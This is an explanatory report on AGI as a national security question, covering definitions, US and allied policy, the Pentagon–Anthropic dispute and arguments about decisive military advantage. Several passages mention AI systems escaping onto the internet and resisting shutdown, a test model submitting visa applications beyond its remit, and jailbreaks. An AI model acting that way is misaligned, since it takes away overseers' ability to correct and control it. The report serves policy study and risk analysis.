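# National security risks of AGI development and their implications for international relations

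## What is AGI, and why is it a security question?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable people do. The term dates from the 1990s, and for a long time only a small group of researchers used it. Since about 2024, defence ministries, legislatures and security think tanks have used it too. If a machine could do the work of an engineer, a hacker, a biologist or a staff officer, and its owner could run as many copies as the available chips allowed, it would affect how states arm, threaten and bargain with one another. There is no official definition of AGI, and the leading proposed definitions differ on which machines would count.

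### What the terms mean

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", in 1997. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same term independently in 2001 and suggested it for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

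Later definitions use different tests. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), uses an economic one, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological one, requiring AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten equally weighted mental abilities, taken from a standard theory of human intelligence. It gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, a score of 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Though that score is now dated, the uneven profile it exposed, which researchers call "jagged", explains much of the disagreement over definitions. A system could do a great deal of paid work and still fail the psychological test,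 or pass it and lack the specialised know-how that employers pay for.

DeepMind researchers have proposed a scale for general AI systems instead of a single threshold. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that a system is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" when it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo reached the Virtuoso level, but only at Go. To measure such progress, Burnell and colleagues have since proposed testing a system on ten faculties, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and calculating what share of them the system outperforms. They admit that good tests barely exist for attention, learning, social understanding and the monitoring of one's own thinking. The comparison group also differs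 between proposals, from "skilled adults" to "a well-educated adult" to "adults who finished secondary school".

Some critics would drop the idea of AGI altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that people are not general either, so a machine that matched their range of abilities would be human-like rather than general. It relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. Hanna and Bender think the term's vagueness is convenient, since each definition suits the financial interests of whoever offers it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the milder charge that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each circulate a definition that fits their own plans, and that the same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another.

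For security purposes, the lack of an agreed definition of AGI is more a practical nuisance than a fatal flaw. A treaty or red line drawn at "AGI" would need a test that both sides accept, and no such test exists, but most arguments about the danger need a much less exact definition. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays by specialists in AI and international relations, who each chose their own definition. It reports that most of these definitions share the same core: the system does valuable tasks at or above human level, over a general range, with some autonomy. This report uses the term in a close sense.

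Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. This is different from "Super Intelligence", which has been the US government's name for all AI since 29 September 2026. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order introducing the name did not change the legal definition of AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and compute means the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run them.

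In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, a paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explains how computing power could take AI from AGI to superintelligence. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Once training ends, the developer can run many copies of the model at once, the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of workers. If each copy is as good at AI research as a laboratory's best few scientists, the research workforce grows by orders of magnitude almost immediately. Its discoveries go into a better model, which does still better research. This feedback loop is called an intelligence explosion. Bengio reports that some experts expect the move from AGI to superintelligence to take between a few months and a few years, though he adds that nothing guarantees it will happen. In *AI National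 Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota take the possibility seriously enough to treat AGI as a brief stage before superintelligence. Their scenarios for Canadian officials exclude a future in which AI levels off at roughly human ability, on the ground that it would not last.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Experts now disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. The review reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments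 without instructions, it scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. It scored lower on practical computer work, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Within days of these statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that an internal model stronger than Astra generated the proposed proof, and that the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The experts whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI came years ago with the first large language models, which were general even when they were barely articulate. Goertzel, after using Astra, finds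 that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

### How AGI differs from the military AI already in use

Armed forces have used AI for years, mostly as software built for a single task, such as identifying vehicles in drone footage, steering aircraft, or forecasting demand for spare parts. American special forces reportedly worked with Silicon Valley contractors on a tool to predict Taliban attacks. Such software raises similarly specific concerns. In 2021 and 2022, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran workshops for Canada's defence researchers on semi-autonomous systems, cybersecurity, and command and control. Participants worried about data quality, how soldiers and machines would work together, and the ethics of autonomous systems. Three years later, CIGI was asking officials to think about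 superintelligence.

AGI differs from earlier AI most obviously in its breadth. A program that recognises tanks cannot plan a supply route, and its failures stay within its task, whereas a general system can do both jobs and many others that no ministry requested. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* treats AI as a capability that is beginning to affect biological research, cyber operations, nuclear stability and military decision-making at the same time, so that a change in one field can spill into another.

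Frontier AI also differs from the first nuclear weapons in that companies own it and sell it to the public. Those weapons came out of a state programme, and the state decided who could see them. Jim Mitre, a former Pentagon strategist now at the research organisation RAND, says one difficulty for the government is that AI is "not being developed by government", so officials have to work to find out what it can do. Bengio expects that some control will have to pass to the state, perhaps through public-private partnerships, but considers outright nationalisation unlikely in present conditions.

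If AGI can do research, that would be its largest difference from narrower AI. It could improve targeting, as a better targeting program does, but also batteries, vaccines, codebreaking and its own successor. This is why the intelligence explosion comes up so often in a literature otherwise about missiles and alliances. It also makes forecasting harder. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* acknowledges at the outset that nobody can know AI's exact trajectory or how it will transform national security, and concludes that policymakers should weigh competing strategies now, before the answer is clear.

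### Some ideas from international relations

Scholars of international relations begin with anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states, not chaos. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Kuwait could appeal to the United Nations, but the armies that drove the Iraqis out belonged to states that had chosen to send them. A government that doubts such help will come has to protect itself, so it watches the balance of power, the distribution of military and economic strength among states. States often ally against one that threatens to outgrow the rest, as the European monarchies did against Napoleon.

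A country that builds a missile shield may only want to protect its cities, but its rival sees that its own missiles may no longer get through and builds more of them. Both countries end up less safe, though neither meant to attack. This is the security dilemma, and it was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such shields in 1972. The dilemma may be worse with AI than with missiles, because a data centre that designs medicines looks much like one that designs weapons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stress that AI's civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical.

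Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act. It can work by denial, which makes an attack look unlikely to succeed (a fortified border), or by punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the gains of even a successful attack (bombing the attacker's cities). Nuclear punishment works only if the victim can still retaliate after being hit, which is called a second-strike capability. The usual example is the missile submarine, which an attacker cannot find and therefore cannot destroy. When two states both have this capability, each can annihilate the other, and neither can prevent this by striking first. Strategists call an attack that destroys all of the enemy's means of retaliation a "splendid first strike".

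A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. There is no clear modern example. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Bengio worries that superintelligence might give its first owner the decisive advantage that the early atomic bomb did not, because that owner could combine cyberattacks, political influence and military force to stop anyone else from building a superintelligence too.

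### Five problems, and a Canadian list of six

In February 2025 Mitre and a RAND colleague, Joel Predd, published a paper that sorts the dangers into five problems. Mitre presented the list to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on 25 March. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, opens by asking the senators what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced that its next model could produce, "at the touch of a button", the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human ones. In this example, a company's product might shift the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace before any official had read the announcement, even though nobody had built a weapon.

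Wonder weapons are capabilities that appear suddenly and give their first owner a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding weaknesses in an enemy's networks that it could carry out a splendid first strike in cyberspace, one that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate with its own cyberattacks.

Systemic shifts in power would come more slowly, as armed forces adopt AGI at scale. Mitre cites the history of military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. AGI could shift the long-standing balances between hiding and finding forces, between a few precise weapons and many cheap ones, and between centralised command and command in the field.

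In the third problem, non-experts gain the means to build weapons of mass destruction, with AGI acting as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step and puts it in context. Mitre grants that building such a weapon takes much more than knowing how. But AI agents, programs that carry out tasks themselves, may help with the practical work too.

Artificial entities with agency are AI systems autonomous enough to count as actors in their own right. One might escape onto the internet, work against its makers' intentions and, at the extreme, resist being switched off because shutdown would prevent it from reaching its objective.

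Finally, instability covers the race itself. States might arm or strike because of what they believe a rival is about to achieve, and Mitre warns that this belief could matter as much as the technology.

The list is not in order of importance, and specialists disagree about how much weight each item deserves. The political scientist James Fearon, for example, worries far more about non-experts with terrible weapons than about wonder weapons.

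Mitre also argues that progress on one problem may make another worse. SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk Mitre gave that June, gives no examples, but it is easy to think of some. A state that fears a rival's wonder weapon can hurry to build its own, which adds to the instability and leaves less time to check whether the system obeys. A state that wants its whole economy to adopt AGI quickly can make powerful models widely available, but some of the people who get them will be the non-experts it fears. Restricting access to the models would slow adoption and leave a few people in control. Bengio sees the same kind of tradeoff in racing, which might keep adversaries from getting there first but would, in Bengio's view, greatly increase the risks to democracy and the risk of losing control. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026)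 also link the problems in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, arguing that people must keep meaningful agency alongside AI and that rivals must keep enough stability among themselves to make that possible.

The day after Mitre's testimony, about thirty security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a workshop that CIGI ran with Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister. They worked from five possible trajectories to 2030, ranging from a stall at today's level to superintelligence. They combined these with whether people can control the systems and whether the frontier has many developers, two, or only one. This gave thirty combinations, and the organisers picked five without asking which was most likely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would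 make it irresponsible to have no plan. Their workshop report lists six dangers, most of which have counterparts on the RAND list.

| Mitre | Cass-Beggs and da Mota |
| --- | --- |
| Wonder weapons | No separate entry |
| Systemic shifts in power | Economic and military decline of countries that adopt AI too slowly |
| Non-experts with weapons of mass destruction | Physical or cyber attacks by rogue actors |
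| Artificial entities with agency | Loss of control to a rogue superintelligence |
| Instability | War arising from competition between AI superpowers |
| No separate entry | Global tyranny, if one unconstrained actor controls AI |
| No separate entry | Gradual displacement of people from decisions, through too much adoption |

The lists differ partly because they come from different countries. Mitre was advising the US Senate, and the United States might own the wonder weapon. The Canadian list leaves out the weapon but includes the tyranny that could follow if a single company, faction or foreign state got far enough ahead. It also counts both too little and too much reliance on AI as dangers. A country that is slow to use AI grows poorer and weaker, while in one that hands over too many decisions, citizens may no longer matter much as workers or voters, even if every individual system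 does what its user asked. Bengio's own list of four threats overlaps with both and has a separate entry for democratic politics, where he expects AI to become more persuasive than any human campaigner.

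## How have defence establishments begun to treat advanced AI?

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued its annual recommendations. The first was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission described AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence than to most definitions of AGI. It also assumed that China is racing to build AGI, though specialists disagree about whether it is.

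The comparison with the Manhattan Project is loose. The US Army ran that project in secret, and the government owned the plants. The commission proposed that AI, cloud and data-centre companies do the work under multiyear government contracts. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give the programme a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which would require suppliers of chips or electrical transformers to fill the programme's orders before anyone else's.

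Congress did not create the programme. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still described AI as a race, but it did not set a goal of building AGI. Most of its ninety-odd measures dealt with permits, power supply, exports and getting agencies to use existing AI. It proposed agreements between the Pentagon and cloud companies to guarantee the armed forces computing power in a national emergency, as well as high-security data centres for military and intelligence work. It also asked a civilian office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test frontier models for dangerous abilities in cyberattack and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In November 2025 the White House compared another scheme, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project, although the scheme has the more modest aim of connecting the Department of Energy's supercomputers and data to AI for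 scientific research.

### Section 1535

Congress put AGI into defence law thirteen months after the commission's report, though in a much more modest form. Section 1535 of the annual defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

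The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Deputy Secretary of Defense lead the committee. The second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau have seats, as do the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The Secretary can add others. Oddly, the list omits the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, whose office writes defence strategy and deals with allies. These members are well placed to decide what to buy and how to train people to use it, but less obviously equipped to think about how a rival would react.

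The committee has six duties, four of which concern the Pentagon's own use of AI. It must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach or achieve AGI. It must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from today's frontier models to chips modelled on the brain. It must assess how such systems would affect military networks, doctrine and training. It must also produce a strategy for adopting them that covers money, staff and how a commander could override a machine. The other two duties concern whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and how the United States could defend itself against their use of it.

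The section does not define AGI, and DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses a definition from IBM to explain the bill. The omission matters less than it might, because "more advanced than any existing" is relative to current technology. The committee has to consider systems beyond the best current model, whether or not anyone agrees to call that model AGI.

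It is unclear whether the committee has done any of this. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public material by 30 June 2026 showing that the committee existed or had met. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either, so the lack of public material is only weak evidence of inaction. In March, Senator Jim Banks had written to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth to request a briefing on the plans within 60 days.

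The timetable is tight. The committee must meet at least once every three months, and the Deputy Secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version for the public. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it may meet only three or four times before then. It has no staff or budget, and its members have full-time jobs running the armed forces, so they may hand the work to subordinates who can draft a report but cannot settle disputes between services. The three lawyers also see some promise in the committee. Pentagon committees have pushed through changes in software and autonomous systems before, and this one will run until 31 December 2027, leaving eleven months after the report to act on its findings if Congress keeps asking about them.

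Section 1533 of the same act deals with AI that the Pentagon already has. It creates a team to write a common method for assessing AI models, but the method is not due until June 2027 and the first assessments not until January 2028. By then, companies will have replaced today's models several times. The requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those still in research. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful tools may be the ones that only a handful of people can use.

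In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Secretary Hegseth wrote that "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what its makers and users intend. Three weeks earlier, Congress had asked for guardrails and human override. The two positions are compatible in principle, but an officer who has to choose between fielding a system this month and testing it for another three months knows that the Secretary prefers fielding it now.

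### New names and old powers

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Lawfare, the order aimed to harden government and private computer systems, protect American technology from theft and build up the country's own advanced AI. One section gives instructions to the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for classified and military networks. Three days later, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could buy the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors.

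The order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), got far more attention but changed less. Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, though Stanciuc notes that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The order did not change the legal definition, but it gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the statutory one. The deadline was 28 November, and it is unclear whether Congress has received a draft.

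The change of name can still do some damage, because "superintelligence" was already a term of art, as Croxton pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) before the order came into force. The government now applies the word even to a program that sorts invoices, so an official who wants to warn a minister about superintelligence in the older sense no longer has an obvious word for it. Statute fixes the steering committee's name and duties, so it must still report to Congress on "artificial general intelligence", even though the president has asked Congress to adopt his vocabulary, as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

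On the same day Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies training frontier models:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including its potential to help with cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and that stop it from breaking into other systems.
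2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

This is a sensible list, and close to how banks manage risk. But the accord has no penalties and no timetable. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that its chief drafter was Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, one of the people the accord is meant to restrain. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon came to the lunch but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed and told reporters that it was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. Both readings fit the text, which allows that laws might eventually make sense.

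Trump announced the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the group and leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, and the government's personnel director, Scott Kupor. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its task is to coordinate federal work on AI and to consult companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026). It has no statutory authority and no budget, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

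The White House chose an intelligence chief to lead the Force, rather than a science adviser or a commerce secretary, which suggests that it now treats advanced AI as a security matter. The Force held its first meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Michael will build a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that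 they would not accept late notification, but the meeting did not discuss any new law or rule requiring companies to notify anyone.

When the US government wanted to compel a company in 2026, it used powers it already had. The Pentagon used procurement law against Anthropic. Ferguson can threaten AI firms because he runs the FTC, which can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the commission had confirmed such an investigation.

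### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for work on frontier AI. Anthropic's model Claude was already in use on classified networks. By early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a public dispute over two of the uses that the company's terms forbade. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the model for any lawful purpose and refused to accept restrictions from a supplier.

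In February Hegseth's department threatened Anthropic with two penalties. It could declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that American law has mostly reserved for companies under the influence of foreign adversaries, and that pushes defence contractors to drop the product. Or it could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply the model on the government's terms. Amodei replied in a statement on 26 February that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The department chose the supply-chain label.

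In August a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, under a different law, by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Four days after the ruling, Amodei signed the accord at the White House. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

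The government has a serious case against letting AI companies decide how the armed forces use their models. No air force would buy a fighter whose manufacturer could decide mid-campaign which targets it may attack. Elected officials, unlike a company's founders, answer to voters and courts for how they use force. Armed forces that build planning, logistics and intelligence around one model also depend on the company that trains its next version. If that company changes the model's behaviour or withdraws it, they may not find out until something fails.

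Anthropic's case rests on what its product can safely do. Amodei argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run weapons without a person in charge, and that surveillance law did not yet account for AI that can combine scattered public data into a picture of anyone's life. A supplier that knows its product will fail under certain conditions is usually right to say so, and a customer that punishes the warning may get fewer warnings from other suppliers.

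The appeals court's reasoning is hard to limit to one company. Every firm that trains and updates its own model can influence it, so OpenAI and Google pose the same risk in principle. Anthropic stood out because it said no. If the government takes the reasoning seriously, it could reduce its dependence by buying from several vendors, as NSPM-11 directs agencies to do, or by insisting on holding its own frozen, tested copy of each model. It could also build its own model, which would revive the commission's proposal in a form closer to the original Manhattan Project. Labelling one supplier does none of these things, and it removed from military use, at least for a time, one of the models that Hegseth's memo had directed the department to adopt faster.

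### The United Kingdom

Britain created a government body to study frontier AI before the United States wrote AGI into defence law. The AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023 within the department for science and technology rather than the defence ministry. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

Unlike the American renaming, this one changed some of the institute's work. The institute dropped bias and freedom of speech from its concerns and concentrated on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child abuse. It set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and promised to work more closely with the defence ministry's laboratory at Porton Down and elsewhere. Its authority did not change. Companies let its researchers test their models voluntarily, and it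 cannot stop a release. It has continued to research whether people could keep control of very capable systems, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for outside work on alignment. If any part of the British state is preparing for AGI, in the sense of studying systems that might escape their operators' control, it is this institute.

Britain's Ministry of Defence has planned mainly for existing AI. Its 2022 strategy aimed to make the armed forces "AI ready". The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposed a "digital targeting web" by 2027, at a cost of about £1 billion. Software would pass targets detected by drones, satellites or ships to the weapon best placed to hit them, in minutes instead of hours. That would be a large change for the British Army, but it would not require anything close to general intelligence. Even this narrower plan may be hard to carry out. In January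 2025, Parliament's defence committee complained of a gap between the ministry's rhetoric on AI and what it was doing.

The drawback of this division of labour is that the people who know most about where frontier models are heading work for a science department, while the people who would have to fight a war shaped by those models work for a different one. Members of the section 1535 committee, by contrast, command forces and budgets, but few of them are likely to have tested a frontier model.

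### China

In Chinese documents, the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. When the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023, some foreign readers took this as a decision to pursue AGI. It may equally have been a response to ChatGPT, which had appeared five months earlier. In the same sentence, the Politburo asked officials to guard against the risks.

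China's major state plans for AI tend to emphasise applying the technology. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and included command decisions, military simulation and equipment among the fields that AI should support. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets of 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government concerned only with reaching AGI first would probably have set targets for frontier development instead of adoption in factories and hospitals. This does not rule out a less public effort to build AGI, and Chinese laboratories say openly that they want to build it.

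Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) describe three stages of modern war: mechanised, "informatised" and "intelligentised". The second depends on networks and precision weapons, and the third on AI throughout, from drone swarms to advice for commanders. China's 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Xi Jinping called at the 2022 party congress for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces. These plans for military AI do not depend on AGI, though AGI would help to achieve them.

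Evidence of what the PLA does with language models is patchier. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with ties to the PLA, including some at its Academy of Military Science, had adapted an openly available Meta model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions. They used an early and fairly small model, so the episode shows interest more than ability. It also illustrates a very different way of obtaining private technology from the Pentagon's. The PLA did not need Meta's consent, because anyone could download the model. As for Chinese companies, the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. A Chinese laboratory that objected to some military use of its model would be unlikely to win a court case against the army.

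A technical committee under China's internet regulator published an AI safety framework in September 2024 that included the possibility of future systems escaping human control. A second version a year later discussed this at greater length. When Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he spoke of unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response. As in Britain, civilian bodies publish most of the thinking about the most advanced systems, while the armed forces write about winning battles. This comparison is uncertain because the PLA publishes little about its actual plans.

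### NATO and three of its partners and members

NATO has few forces of its own, so its AI policy consists largely of common rules. Its first AI strategy, from October 2021, committed members to six principles, including that a person remains accountable and that operators can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The July 2024 revision was a plan for using existing AI responsibly and quickly. It responded to generative AI, which produces text and images, and called for shared testing methods.

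In March 2025 NATO also bought a version of Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff officers pick out targets and plan operations. The purchase took about six months, which is very fast for NATO. The alliance's command in Europe now relies on an American company for a central tool, and the Anthropic affair has given European governments a new reason to ask what happens if the US government and a supplier get into a dispute.

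France had been asking such questions for longer. In 2024 it created a defence AI agency, AMIAD, with about €300 million a year and a classified supercomputer, so that the armed forces could train models on secret data without sending the data abroad. In January 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, the leading French AI company, giving the forces and several public research bodies access to its models. France has thus tried to secure a privately developed capability by supporting a domestic supplier and controlling the computers that run its models. However, Mistral's models have trailed the American frontier, so a sovereign French model will provide only partial security if AGI is first developed in California.

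Japan's defence ministry published its first basic policy on AI in July 2024. It chose seven fields for using AI, including detecting targets in radar and satellite images, command, logistics, cybersecurity and office work. Part of the reason was that the Self-Defense Forces struggle to recruit from a shrinking population. The policy is to use AI to support human judgement and make up for staff shortages, and it is not driven by general intelligence.

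European AI law mostly excludes defence. Stan reports that the EU ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI in May 2026. The convention excludes matters of national defence, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. An AI company selling in Europe therefore has binding duties over its civilian models, while ministries that buy its military systems must follow national rules and the laws of war.

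Canada comes closest to the American statute in subject. Security officials at CIGI's Ottawa workshop thought through the arrival of AGI and superintelligence, but the workshop had no binding force. The defence department's AI strategy, published in 2024, is less ambitious. It aims for the armed forces to be able to use AI throughout their work by 2030.

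## Could AGI give one state a decisive military advantage?

The Pentagon, the PLA and NATO mostly plan for AI that helps their forces do familiar work faster. Some strategists, however, expect that the first country to build superintelligence could disarm a nuclear rival without being harmed itself. If so, a government has reason to race, or to stop others from racing, almost regardless of the consequences, but if the strategists are wrong, those policies are expensive and dangerous for very little gain.

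*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance, leaving rivals at that state's mercy. Against another nuclear power, only a strategic monopoly would be decisive, because a rival with a working deterrent could still destroy the attacker's cities.

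### The case for a wonder weapon

*The Free World Must Prevail*, one of the *Situational Awareness* essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, argues that superintelligence could give one state a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who might work through a century of military technology in less than ten years. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show the value of a technological lead. The two armies were similar in size and the Iraqis had had months to dig in, yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks that 20 to 30 years of technology separated the two armies, and that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could open a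 gap as wide. A few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were fast.

A nuclear deterrent is a much harder target than tanks in a desert. The attacker would probably begin with cyberattacks. Retaliation depends on sensors that detect an attack, computers that assess it, communication links that carry the order and electronics that launch the weapon. All of these run on software, and large programs contain undiscovered flaws. Human experts search for them slowly, but thousands of copies of an expert AI could search all these systems at once, write code to exploit each flaw, and save it all for use on a single day. Aschenbrenner expects superhuman hacking that could shut down any military without its own superintelligence.

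Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a smaller version, in which an AI-enabled cyberweapon suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure but leaves its nuclear weapons intact. This is easier to believe because power and water companies often leave known software flaws unrepaired for years. The plant may be unable to stop, the software's maker may have closed, or another machine may work only with the old version. Hendrycks and colleagues call this delay "patch lag", and it is one reason they think AI will often favour the attacker.

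Hacking might not reach every weapon, so the attacker would also have to find the rest, including submarines at sea and mobile launchers. AI could combine readings from many kinds of sensor, each too weak to mean much alone, to make the ocean "transparent" and reveal the launchers. Aschenbrenner also suggests that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage the weapons.

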